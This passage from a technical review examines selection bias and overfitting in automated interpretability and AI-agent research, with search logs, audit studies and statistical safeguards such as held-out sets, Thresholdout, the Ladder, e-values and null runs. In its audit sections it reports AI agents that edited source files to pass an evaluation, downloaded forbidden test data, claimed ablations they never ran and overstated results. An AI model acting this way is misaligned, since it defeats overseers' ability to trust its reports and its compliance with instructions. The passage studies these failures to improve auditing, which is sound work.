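The earlier formulas for selection bias need the number of candidates, the number of examples and the correlation between scores. A published score often comes with only the number of examples. InterpAgent's win rates, for instance, were hard to interpret partly because the paper does not report how many refinements each feature received. A complete history would contain the following:

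| What to record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every explanation and its score, including those from abandoned branches | How many candidates could have won |
| Which examples each score used, and the result on each example | Whether the search reused test data, and how strongly the candidates' scores are correlated |
| Every prompt, including the feedback in it | What the proposer knew when it wrote each explanation |
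| Reruns and failed runs | How many extra chances a candidate had to score well by luck |
| The metric, the judge and its settings, and the time of any change | Whether two scores are comparable |
| The stopping rule, and when the researchers set it | Whether the search ended because a score happened to be high |

Results on individual examples are easy to leave out of a search log. If the log records only that two explanations each got 28 of 40 excerpts right, an auditor cannot tell whether they were the same 28, and so cannot estimate the correlation between the explanations' scores.

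*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes a system that records most of this automatically. Its agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, searches for the best settings for training a neural network to steer a spacecraft. One log lists the successful experiments, and a second lists every proposal, including invalid ones, failures and decisions to stop. Before each run, the agent must write down its hypothesis and a numerical result that would count against it. The system rejects any configuration the agent has already tried, so the agent can't resubmit one to get a better score by chance.

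The explicit rules for ending a search also include reaching the target, exceeding the budget, failing three times in a row, and going six successful runs without an improvement larger than the measured noise. An agent that has not reached the target can stop only after at least six experiments covering four kinds of setting.

Work done in conversation with a chatbot usually leaves no record of the search. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, uses the term "invisible forking" for cases where an analyst makes a series of choices after seeing results and the final output shows no sign of the alternatives. AI makes this more likely because a new analysis takes seconds, the assistant does not keep track of earlier attempts, and each change feels like a refinement.

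In one of Ashton's examples, a team asks an AI assistant whether a new approval rule reduced unnecessary medical imaging. The first analysis finds a 3% reduction, which is not significant. The analyst adds controls for age and sex, excludes emergency scans, then keeps only patients with continuous insurance. The estimate rises to 9% and the p-value falls to 0.01. Each choice is defensible, but the team reports only the last of four analyses. If the rule had no effect and the four tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one reached significance at the 5% level. These tests share most of their data, so the actual chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

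Ashton's paper is conceptual and is about causal claims, not the choice of predictive models, but the same thing can easily happen in interpretability when a researcher tries several explanations in a notebook and saves the best one. Asking researchers to disclose these choices afterwards may not be enough. Ashton cites a study by He and Bu of 5.2 million papers, in which only 0.1% of those published after 2023 explicitly disclosed using AI, although 70% of the journals had a disclosure policy.

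### How to read a search log

The following log is invented. A system is looking for an explanation of one feature and has two sets of 40 excerpts, one for the search and one for a final test.

| Line | Action | Excerpts | Metric | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan: score three explanations on the search set, then test the best one once | | Detection | |
| 2 | Score A, "apologies" | Search | Detection | 0.70 |
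| 3 | Score B, "apologies in emails" | Search | Detection | 0.75 |
| 4 | Score B again | Search | Detection | 0.80 |
| 5 | Score C, "apologies for a delay" | Search | Detection | 0.775 |
| 6 | Score B | Test | Detection | 0.65 |
| 7 | Score D, "polite regret" | Search | Fuzzing | 0.85 |
| 8 | Score E, "regret about lateness" | Search | Fuzzing | 0.90 |
| 9 | Score E | Test | Fuzzing | 0.80 |
| 10 | Report: "E has an accuracy of 0.80 on held-out excerpts" | | | |

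An auditor can start by counting the scorings in the search history. There are eight, six on the search set and two on the test set, and they cover five explanations. The plan allowed only three explanations and one test.

The rerun on line 4 changed the outcome of the first stage. Explanation B had first scored 0.75, below C's 0.775. The judge gave B a higher score the second time, and the system kept that score without rescoring A or C.

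Sorting the log by metric shows that the metric changed on line 7, immediately after the disappointing test result. Nobody scored A, B or C by fuzzing, so the log contains no fair comparison between them and E. Fuzzing may be easier for this feature. To check this, the auditor could score B and E with both metrics on new excerpts.

Sorting by excerpts shows that the system used the test set on lines 6 and 9. It continued because of the result on line 6, so the test excerpts were no longer held out when it tested E. If B and E both had a true accuracy of 0.70, made independent errors and were scored with the same metric, the better of their two test scores would be about four points too high on average. The inflation could be larger if the proposer had also seen which test excerpts B got wrong.

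The log can also help an auditor avoid wrongly concluding that a search overfit severely. Explanation B's score fell from 0.80 on the search set to 0.65 on the test set, but a 15-point drop is unremarkable here. Choosing the best of three equally good explanations on 40 excerpts inflates the winner's score by about 6 points, and the difference between two scores on sets of this size has a standard error of about 10 points.

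### Audits with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues had already shown that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 favor good test results. They then tested whether logs help an auditor find faults in the two systems' research. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. Some faults, such as data leakage and misuse of metrics, were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so they inserted them by hand. To create leakage, for example, they edited the code to put the test data into the training set and changed the logs to match.

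The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, with written rules for spotting each fault. It read only the final paper in one condition and also received the logs and code in the other.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults detected, paper alone | Faults detected, with logs and code | False positives, paper alone | False positives, with logs and code |
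|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Selective reporting is the fault closest to selection bias. When the auditor also had the logs and code, the share of selective reporting cases it caught more than doubled, with almost no change in false positives, but it still missed a third of these cases.

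A false-positive rate of 30% is a serious problem when faults are uncommon. If one project in ten had a fault, an auditor with the overall rates in the table would flag about 35 of every 100 projects, and only about 8 of those would be faulty. The flags are therefore useful for choosing which projects to examine more closely, but they aren't enough to establish that a project is faulty.

The evidence for selective reporting is also weaker than Luo and colleagues suggest. They report p-values below $10^{-7}$ for all four faults using Fisher's exact test, but applying that test to their published accuracies for selective reporting, with 200 projects in each condition, gives about 0.001. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The experiment also added logs and code at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributed.

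Logs can also record why a system made choices that its paper doesn't mention. Luo and colleagues found that Agent Laboratory, like The AI Scientist v2, sometimes changed the supplied data without mentioning it in the paper. In one project, Agent Laboratory generated a synthetic dataset, and its logs recorded faster training or prototyping as the reason.

### How the organisation of a log affects an audit

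A complete log can still be hard to use. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, the resulting report and the code as a linked series of checkpoints. A scientist can choose the hypothesis for each round of work and use a separate audit agent to question the record.

To test the audit agent, the researchers took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They did the same with projects by Kosmos, another AI research system, and by a general coding agent. They repeated the test with five different choices of which claims to alter. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the average $F_1$ for finding the altered claims was 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's full record and 0.268 with its report alone. The auditor scored lower on the other two systems' records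 than on DiscoveryAgent's.

Half of the claims were false, so an auditor that flagged all 50 would have an $F_1$ of 0.67. The score of 0.268 therefore probably means the auditor flagged few claims when it had no record to check them against. It does not mean that reading a report is worse than knowing nothing.

All three auditors missed an omission that bears directly on overfitting. The coding agent's original report included a warning that the agent had used the same validation set to choose its model and to evaluate the final result, but the altered report left this warning out. The evidence was in the record, spread across separate experiments. An auditor can identify a changed number by finding the original, but to discover that a warning is missing, the auditor has to realise that the problem exists. Here, that meant connecting the use of the validation set in one experiment with its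 use in another.

This is only one case, but it suggests that logs would be easier to audit if every entry recorded the set of examples it used, as in the ten-line log. A short program could then list every use of the validation set, so auditors would not need to notice the pattern while reading thousands of lines.

Other misses had similar causes. One altered report raised the share of stars with data in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors caught this, because the summary in Kosmos's record pointed to a different file for the true figure. In the coding agent's record, several summaries mixed results from different versions of a model, so two of nine audits missed an inflated score.

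Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help human reviewers find errors. They generated a paper from an earlier project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, inserted errors and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had only the paper and code, and they found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent, and they found an average of 3.50.

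The difference is large, but with four people per group, even a complete separation between the groups would give a two-sided p-value no lower than 0.029 in an exact rank test. The study also can't separate the benefit of a better record from the benefit of an AI assistant. Of the 33 problems that the group with audit agents reported, 19 did not match any inserted error. Some of these may have been real faults, and others false alarms. In one session, the audit agent withdrew an objection after a reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

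In the most convincing example, which was unplanned, an audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data during the protein project despite instructions not to. The audit agent also identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and resumed from there. Without the checkpoints, they might have had to discard the whole project or guess which results were still valid.

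### Rerunning interpretability research

Some faults become visible only when someone runs the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an auditor for interpretability research that runs on Claude Code. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or models. They tried it on 30 projects: ten in which an AI agent replicated published work, ten in which an agent investigated an open question, and ten by human researchers.

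Human experts used the same checklists and agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of the checks. When the researchers stopped it from running code, or gave it only the report, agreement fell to about 45%. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 faults that the experts identified, plus 51 others. Those 67 are just under half of the 138 faults found in total, so the high agreement comes partly from checks where neither found a fault.

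An agent studying how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but its code used only the first 20 examples, and its report did not mention this. MechEvalAgent obtained 0.72 on the full dataset, so the shortcut happened to lower the agent's score. However, a correlation of about 0.7 from 20 examples has a standard error of roughly 0.12, so an agent that tried several subsets could easily have found one that gave a much higher score.

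In other projects, the conclusions contradicted the results. A replication of the IOI circuit concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although the circuit retained -4.2% of the model's performance. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025), a talk about an early version of MechEvalAgent, described an agent whose validation step only checked whether a component was in its own list of components. Other agents claimed to have run ablations (tests that disable a component) that did not appear in their code.

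MechEvalAgent missed 20 faults that people caught, including a case of selective reporting. An agent had reported a support value of +0.13 for a neuron as if it applied to a whole set of tasks, but it came only from a translation task.

The evaluation's human experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one expert assessor. MechEvalAgent ran three times on each project and counted a check as failed if any run failed it, which finds more faults but also produces more false alarms. The experts gave its assessments an average rating above 4.7 out of 5, but without independent reviewers, it is hard to know how many of the 51 additional faults were real and important.

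An auditor can also alter the evidence. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a passing grade, though its instructions prohibited this. Bai and colleagues responded with stricter instructions, limits on file access and version control. For the same reason, neither the agent that runs a search nor the one that audits it should be able to change the log. Tan acknowledged in the talk that his team did not yet know how to evaluate an automated evaluator.

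### Accurate reports can still contain selection bias

An audit may find nothing wrong with a report even when its main score is far too high. Suppose a researcher honestly describes the search from the earlier example, with 100 equally good explanations and 25 excerpts, and reports the best score. The log matches the report, and anyone who reruns the code will get about the same number, but on average that number is about 21 points too high. The tests with altered claims measured how well auditors detect misreporting, so they provide no evidence that auditors can estimate this kind of error.

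Estimating selection bias requires a calculation. If the log contains the result for every explanation on every excerpt, an auditor can do the following:

1. Divide the excerpts into two halves at random.
2. Find the explanation with the highest score on the first half.
3. Subtract its score on the second half from its score on the first.
4. Repeat with many random divisions and average the differences.

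The average is larger than the bias on the full set because each half has fewer excerpts. If the candidates are about equally good, dividing by $\sqrt2$ corrects for this. The method needs no new data or judge calls, but it works properly only if the proposer wrote the explanations without feedback. If the proposer saw errors from both halves, its later explanations may fit both, and the calculation will miss this adaptive overfitting, which can be measured only with new excerpts.

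Jain and Linares estimated part of the bias by rerunning the leading configurations from each search. Training a neural network involves random choices, controlled by a number called the seed, so the same settings can give different results. They first ran a baseline configuration with ten seeds to measure this noise. They then reran the leading configurations with ten new seeds and accepted an improvement only if the average was at least two standard deviations better than the baseline.

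The reruns changed the winner in both problems. In one, a spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone, and lower scores were better. The best single run of the search scored 0.33, but the same configuration averaged 0.61 with new seeds. Another configuration averaged 0.38, with much less variation, and became the final choice. In a simpler rendezvous problem, the best single run missed its target by 0.094 metres, while the configuration chosen after the reruns missed by an average of 0.101 metres. Luck therefore had a large effect on the first search and almost none on the second, although both used the same agent and rules.

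Both final configurations passed the audit, improving on the baseline by 5.2 and 15 standard deviations. These margins show that the agent improved on the starting settings, but not that the chosen configuration was the best one it tried.

The researchers also reversed the agent's changes one at a time to see which mattered. For the rendezvous problem, reversing any one of four changes made no measurable difference, but reversing all four together nearly doubled the error, from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. The same could be true of clauses in a long explanation, so an auditor who removes them one by one should also test the shortened explanation as a whole.

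New seeds remove only one source of luck. Each score was an average over 128 starting positions, and the paper does not describe a final test on different ones. If the positions stayed the same, the search could have overfitted to them, and the audit would not have detected it. Jain and Linares also ran the agent only once on each problem, so they could not measure how much its searches vary between runs. In interpretability, the equivalent of a new seed is having the judge score the same excerpts again, which does not correct for a lucky choice of excerpts, only for a lucky judgment.

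### What a log cannot show

The experiments with inserted faults all gave the auditor a record that could expose the fault. Luo and colleagues changed the logs to match the leakage they had inserted, and Queen and colleagues altered the claims but left the underlying records intact. Neither experiment tested whether an auditor would notice if part of the record were missing.

A researcher might try 20 prompts in a private notebook and start the official log with the best one. Every entry in the log would be accurate, but the other 19 attempts would be missing. Outside records can sometimes reveal such omissions. The ten-line log implies 320 judgments, one for each excerpt in each of eight scorings. If the company that supplies the judge had charged for 3,200 judgments, about nine tenths of the scoring would be missing from the log.

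Earlier work can also influence a search. A researcher may choose a feature because a colleague found it easy to explain, or a metric because it favoured similar methods in published papers. These choices can depend on previous results from the same dataset, but researchers make them before the first entry in the search history.

A search log does not record what a language model learned in training. When DiscoveryAgent downloaded its test data, the log showed the download and the round in which it happened. A model that had seen the same data in training would not have needed to download it. An agent that remembers the IOI circuit could propose the right answer at the first attempt, and its log would look like an unusually efficient search. Jain and Linares withheld the target score and the baseline from their agent so that it could not copy a good configuration from its instructions. Claude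 still had its prior knowledge about training neural networks, and the log does not distinguish that knowledge from what the agent learned in its experiments.

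## Safeguards and how well they have worked

Most safeguards against overfitting come from statistics and machine learning, and interpretability researchers have tried few of them. Their tradeoffs also differ in interpretability, where new text is easy to get but scoring sets are often tiny.

### A held-out set used once

The simplest safeguard is to set some examples aside before the search and use them only once, to score the explanation the search selects. That score is unbiased no matter how many explanations the search tried or what feedback it used. The method requires extra examples, and the score's precision depends on how many are set aside.

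Interpretability researchers test explanations on new text. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia describes as responding to web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the feature, because it responds to a single programming language, Dart. This kind of check can expose a bad explanation, but it measures how much a search inflated the explanation's score only if the researchers also report the score from the search.

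Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the inflation in a closely related loop. In each of 20 generations, a language model writes four new versions of the instruction it uses for a task. The loop keeps the best version if it beats the current instruction on a small selection set. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). With 16 selection items, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items, depending on the task and model. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and design before these runs began.

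A small audit after 19 generations removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its root-mean-square error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The audit compared the starting instruction with the current one on 64 items that had played no part in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 items uses to evaluate its candidates. The remaining error is still about as large as the average real gain, so measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. Shrinking each accepted gain according to the noise in the scores needs no new items and removed most of the average bias, but it left a root-mean-square error of 10.7 points.

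Held-out examples also have to differ in content from those used in the search. Hu and Tang found that 12 questions in their held-out TREC set also appeared word for word in the pool that supplied the selection items. Removing them did not change the conclusions. But web text contains many duplicates, so anyone collecting new excerpts for a feature should check for them.

### Fresh examples in every round

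A loop can also draw a new scoring set for each round. Each explanation's score is then unbiased, because the proposer wrote the explanation before the loop drew the examples. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes this as the only approach known to be safe before that paper. But ten rounds need ten times as many examples as one. SAIA, the agent that explains vision models, already generates new images for each test.

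Fresh examples prevent adaptive overfitting but not selection bias. When several explanations are scored in one round, the highest score is still inflated, and a search that stops at its first success is still more likely to succeed by chance the more attempts it makes.

Scoring revisions on fresh examples can let a loop get steadily worse. A revision that lowers accuracy by one standard error of the measured difference will still look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain averages about half a standard error. In Hu and Tang's model, a loop can accept one such revision after another, each with a reported gain. On a reused set, the current instruction keeps the lucky score that got it accepted, which may make it harder for later revisions to replace it. Hu and Tang tried redrawing the selection set every generation in one setting, with three runs, and it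 did not raise the final gain.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for cases where collecting new data is expensive. It lets an analyst check many hypotheses against one held-out set while revealing very little about that set. In the terms used here, it works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold $T$, a noise level and a budget $B$, and add random noise to the threshold.
2. For each explanation, compute its score on the scoring set and on the held-out set.
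3. If the two scores differ by less than the noisy threshold, return the score from the scoring set. The proposer learns only that the two are close.
4. If they differ by more, return the held-out score with noise added, reduce $B$ by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when $B$ reaches zero.

The noise ensures that no single held-out example has much influence on the answers, a property called differential privacy. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the analyst has submitted $B$ explanations that substantially overfit the scoring set. The analyst can also submit an enormous number of explanations that do not overfit.

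In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues generated a training set and a held-out set, each with 10,000 examples. The labels were random and the 10,000 attributes were pure noise. A simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its true accuracy was 50%, but its accuracy on the reused held-out set was over 63%. Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, prevented this overfitting. When 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection to the label, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

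The proof requires far more data than this experiment used. For 100 explanations, a tolerance of ten points, a 5% failure probability and a budget of five, its formula gives about 6.9 million held-out examples. Testing each explanation on its own fresh set would take about 41,500 examples in total, by Hoeffding's inequality. Thresholdout would need fewer examples than separate fresh sets only with more than about 16,000 explanations. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's constants for direct use, but the comparison suggests that Thresholdout has little to offer when new excerpts are easy to obtain.

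Small scoring sets are an even bigger obstacle. If both sets have 25 excerpts and an explanation has a true accuracy of 0.70, its two scores will differ by more than 0.04 about 64% of the time by chance alone. A few explanations would use up the budget. Another limit, described in *The Generic Holdout* (2018), is that the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. The paper recommends using such methods to explore one dataset and confirming the results on another. None of the interpretability systems described above uses Thresholdout.

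### The Ladder

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for public competition rankings, needs no second dataset. It limits what participants learn from the scoring set:

1. Choose a step size $\eta$ and set the published best score to zero.
2. Score each new explanation on the scoring set.
3. If it beats the published best by more than $\eta$, round its score to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish that.
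4. Otherwise, return the old published best again.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the published best score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times, where $\eta$ is the step size. This leaves few possible sequences of feedback. With a suitable step size, the error in the best score is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ after $k$ explanations are scored on $n$ examples. With 1,000 examples, a step of 0.1 and a 5% failure probability, the proof gives a margin of 33 points after 100 explanations and 38 after 10,000. These margins are too wide to certify an explanation, but they grow very little as the search gets longer. With exact scores, the general margin after 100 rounds was 59 points.

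Choosing the step size in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It publishes a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions, measured on the same examples.

In Blum and Hardt's test, this version did much better than its proof guarantees. They adapted the majority-vote attack to combine only the guesses that had set a new best score, and ran it on 4,000 random labels. The final score was no further from its true value than the best random guess would be by chance. Each new best score makes the next one less likely, so the attack has few useful guesses to combine.

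They also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real Kaggle competition from its 1,785 valid submissions. Only a few of the top ten changed places, and the differences between the two rankings were not statistically significant. This competition showed little overfitting, so the result suggests that the Ladder does little harm when rankings are already reliable, but it doesn't show whether the Ladder prevents overfitting.

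A participant with several accounts can get around the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem would arise if a developer ran 20 agents on one scoring set, each with its own Ladder, and compared the results. To prevent this, the agents would have to share one published best score. The interpretability systems above do not use the Ladder, but the experiments with record-only feedback suggest that research agents can work well without exact scores.

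### Stricter rules for accepting a revision

A loop could also demand stronger evidence before it replaces the current candidate. Hu and Tang compared several rules:

- Greedy acceptance keeps the best new version if it scores any higher than the current one.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best version on half of the selection items and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half.
- McNemar's test looks only at items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and requires significance at the 5% level.
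- A Bayes gate uses earlier runs to estimate how good revisions usually are, shrinks the measured gain accordingly, and accepts the revision if the estimate is still positive.

With independent noise, the last rule amounts to a minimum measured gain of

$$\tau^*=-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a revision, $s$ is how much true effects vary, and $e$ is the standard error of a measured gain. If the average revision costs 9 points, true effects vary by 7 points and the standard error is 8 points, a revision should appear to gain about 12 points before the loop accepts it. Such pessimism is often justified. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were improvements.

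The following table averages the published results over the four main combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each.

| Rule | Selection items | Gain in held-out accuracy | Selection score minus held-out accuracy | Revisions accepted | Accepted revisions that cost at least 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 16 | 7.2 points | 16.7 points | 69 | 13 |
| Select-then-confirm | 16 | 5.6 | 13.1 | 31 | 4 |
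| Bayes gate | 16 | 5.0 | 15.9 | 50 | 14 |
| McNemar's test | 16 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| Greedy | 64 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 111 | 19 |
| Greedy | 256 | 11.8 | 2.6 | 150 | 17 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. McNemar's test had the smallest gap at 16 items mainly because it accepted almost nothing. With so few items, the smallest result that passes is five wins and no losses, an apparent gain of 31 points. The differences between greedy acceptance and the other two rules could be due to chance.

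Larger selection sets reduced the gap much more reliably. They also raised the real gain on TREC, though not on the other two tasks. The benefit depends on how many evaluations are available, because scoring each candidate on more items leaves fewer evaluations for trying other candidates. In GEPA, a published tool for improving instructions, 256 items gave no larger real gain than 16 for the same number of evaluations, because the smaller set allowed about ten times as much search. GEPA's reported gains were still unreliable. Starting from a program it had already improved, GEPA with 16 items reported a further gain of 25 points on each of two tasks, when the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

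These experiments tested instructions with exact right-or-wrong scoring. Results may differ for feature explanations, especially if an LLM judge adds its own errors, but the scoring sets are about the same size as those in many interpretability systems.

### Combining tests with e-values

A researcher who tests several predictions of one explanation needs a way to combine the results that doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use e-values to combine results this way in POPPER, the system they present in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*.

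An e-value is a number $E\ge0$, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality,

$$\Pr\left(E\ge\frac1\alpha\right)\le\alpha.$$

Rejecting the null hypothesis when an e-value is 10 or more keeps the false-positive rate to at most 10%. If each new e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before, the product of the e-values is also an e-value, so the researcher can check the product after every test and decide whether to continue.

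POPPER converts a p-value $p$ into an e-value with the formula $e=\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. For a true null hypothesis, $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the average is exactly 1:

$$\int_0^1\kappa p^{\kappa-1}\,dp=1.$$

In the paper's example, one language-model agent proposes tests of whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune signal interleukin-2 (IL-2), and another runs them. The published figures fit $\kappa=1/2$, which gives $e=1/(2\sqrt p)$.

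| Round | Prediction tested | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZAP70's protein physically interacts with IL-2 pathway proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | ZAP70's activity correlates with that of IL-2 pathway genes | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Genetic variants that affect ZAP70 also affect the pathway | No result | 0.5 (implied by the final product) | 1.3 |
| 4 | Rare variants of ZAP70 are linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

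The e-value method counts failed tests against the hypothesis, whereas a search that stops at its first success ignores them. The method is less sensitive, though, and a single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach an e-value of 10.

To measure the false-positive rate, the researchers shuffled the columns of real datasets so that the hypotheses were false. The target rate was 10%, and POPPER wrongly confirmed 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of hypotheses on three benchmarks. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values from independent tests, wrongly confirmed 31.1%, 26.4% and 17.3%. On the unshuffled data, POPPER confirmed 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses.

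The guarantee depends on how well the language model designs and screens the tests. The agent that designs each test sees only descriptions of the data, so it cannot choose tests based on their results. A second check removes tests that are irrelevant to the hypothesis. Without it, the false-positive rate rose to 34% on one benchmark. The rate reached 78% with Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model.

Huang, Jin and colleagues tested POPPER in fields such as biology and economics, not interpretability, but the method could apply to an explanation of a feature, such as "informal French". POPPER's agent could predict that the feature activates more on informal French than on formal French, then test this on new sentences. Comparing French with English would be irrelevant, because a feature for all French text would also pass. If the proposer revises the explanation after a test, the product of e-values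 must restart at 1, since the earlier results shaped the new explanation. Testing 20 explanations with a combined false-positive rate of 10% would require a product of 200 for each.

### Leaving out one kind of text

A test for overfitting to a corpus should leave out a whole category of data. In *MAGNET*, Kim and Park (2026) used leave-one-context-out validation to check an automated search that classifies videos as safe or unsafe. They fitted the settings on all contexts except one and tested them on the one left out. Using a separate decision threshold for each context overfitted small groups of videos, with a gap of 0.0204 in balanced accuracy. Adjusting the predicted probabilities for each context and using one common threshold reduced the gap to zero.

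The search as a whole may still have overfitted despite the gap of zero, because it tried about 5,000 configurations and used the same 592 videos to analyse errors, choose models and decide when to stop. Every context had therefore influenced the final design. Kim and Park acknowledge this risk and recommend a separate test set for the final result. The videos belong to their company, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test.

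In interpretability, a hypothesis could be tested on a source left out of the search, such as web pages, novels, program code or transcripts of speech. This matters because a study of BERT found neurons whose apparent meaning changed between Quora, Wikipedia and novels. For a clean test, the search must not use the omitted source at any stage, so each source tested this way requires another full search.

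### Null runs

A null run measures how good a score the search can produce when there is nothing to find. For a feature, it has four steps:

1. Shuffle the activations across texts, so that each excerpt receives the activations of another. Keep copies and passages from the same document together.
2. Repeat the entire search on the shuffled data, including the choice of top-activating excerpts, the feedback and the number of rounds.
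3. Record the best score.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, and compare the best score of the real search with the best scores of the null runs.

As in the earlier comparison of a trained network with random ones, the p-value is the share of all runs, counting the real one, whose best score is at least as high as the real run's. With 99 null runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The null runs reproduce both the correlation between explanations and the effect of feedback, so the method needs no formula for either. The proposer has to be rerun on each shuffled dataset, because shuffling only a finished explanation's scores would leave out the proposer's adaptation to the data.

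Suppose a search tries 20 independent explanations on 25 excerpts, about half of them active. On shuffled data, each explanation has a true accuracy of 0.50, but the best of the 20 scores about 0.69 on average. The best explanation gets at least 19 excerpts right in about 14% of shuffled searches and at least 20 right in about 4%. A search on the real data would therefore need a best score of at least 0.80 (20 of 25) to be significant at the 5% level.

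A winning score can be statistically significant and still inaccurate. If all 20 explanations have a true accuracy of 0.70, the best score in the real search will typically be about 0.87. Null runs almost never score that high, so the test correctly shows that the explanations are better than chance, but the winning score overstates their accuracy by 17 points. Null runs also cannot detect overfitting to the corpus or the judge, and a feature of a random transformer that responds to a single word would pass easily.

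The main cost comes from repeating the search. InterpAgent's loop cost $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini. At that rate, 99 null runs would cost about $0.60 for one feature and $59,400 for 100,000 features. Doing one null run for each of a few hundred features would cost less and show how high null scores typically are across the project. The agent should run for a fixed number of rounds, because an agent that decides when to stop might stop sooner on shuffled data.

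Researchers have tested parts of this idea. Dwork and colleagues' experiment with random labels is a null run for a simple statistical search, and POPPER's shuffled columns serve the same purpose. In interpretability, Heap and colleagues explained features of a model that received random noise instead of token embeddings, but they generated each explanation in one pass. None of the interpretability studies above reports null runs of a complete propose-score-refine loop.

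### A worked protocol

In an example that combines several safeguards, a search tries 20 explanations of a feature on 25 excerpts from film subtitles, and the best one gets 22 right. The researchers then freeze its wording and run three tests, changing one thing at a time.

| Test of the winner | What changes | Invented score | Standard error | What a drop can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 excerpts used in the search | | 0.88 | Not valid after selection | |
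| 1,000 fresh subtitle excerpts, same judge | The excerpts | 0.70 | 0.014 | Selection bias and adaptive overfitting |
| 1,000 excerpts from letters and essays, same judge | The source | 0.58 | 0.016 | Overfitting to the corpus |
| The 1,000 fresh subtitle excerpts, different judge | The judge | 0.66 | 0.015 | Overfitting to the judge |

The first test replaces 0.88 with a reliable estimate of about 0.70. Luck alone could explain the whole drop, as in the null-run example. The test cannot separate selection bias from adaptive overfitting, but it removes both from the reported score. The fresh excerpts should have the same mixture of active and inactive text as the original 25, because a different mixture could also lower the score. The test should also include inactive excerpts that resemble active ones, as a separate group.

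A lower score on letters and essays might only mean that they are harder to judge, and a lower score from the second judge might only mean that it is less capable. Researchers can check this by running the same tests on a one-shot explanation. If the winning explanation loses 12 points on the new source and the one-shot explanation loses 11, the search probably did not overfit the corpus much. If the one-shot explanation loses only two, the search is the likely cause of the winning explanation's larger drop.

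The protocol uses 500 judgments in the search and 3,000 afterwards. At the price Paulo and colleagues reported for detection scoring, this comes to about 20 cents per feature. Including the one-shot explanation roughly doubles that. A large project could save money by testing only a random sample of its features, but that would not certify each explanation.

### When a failed test restarts the search

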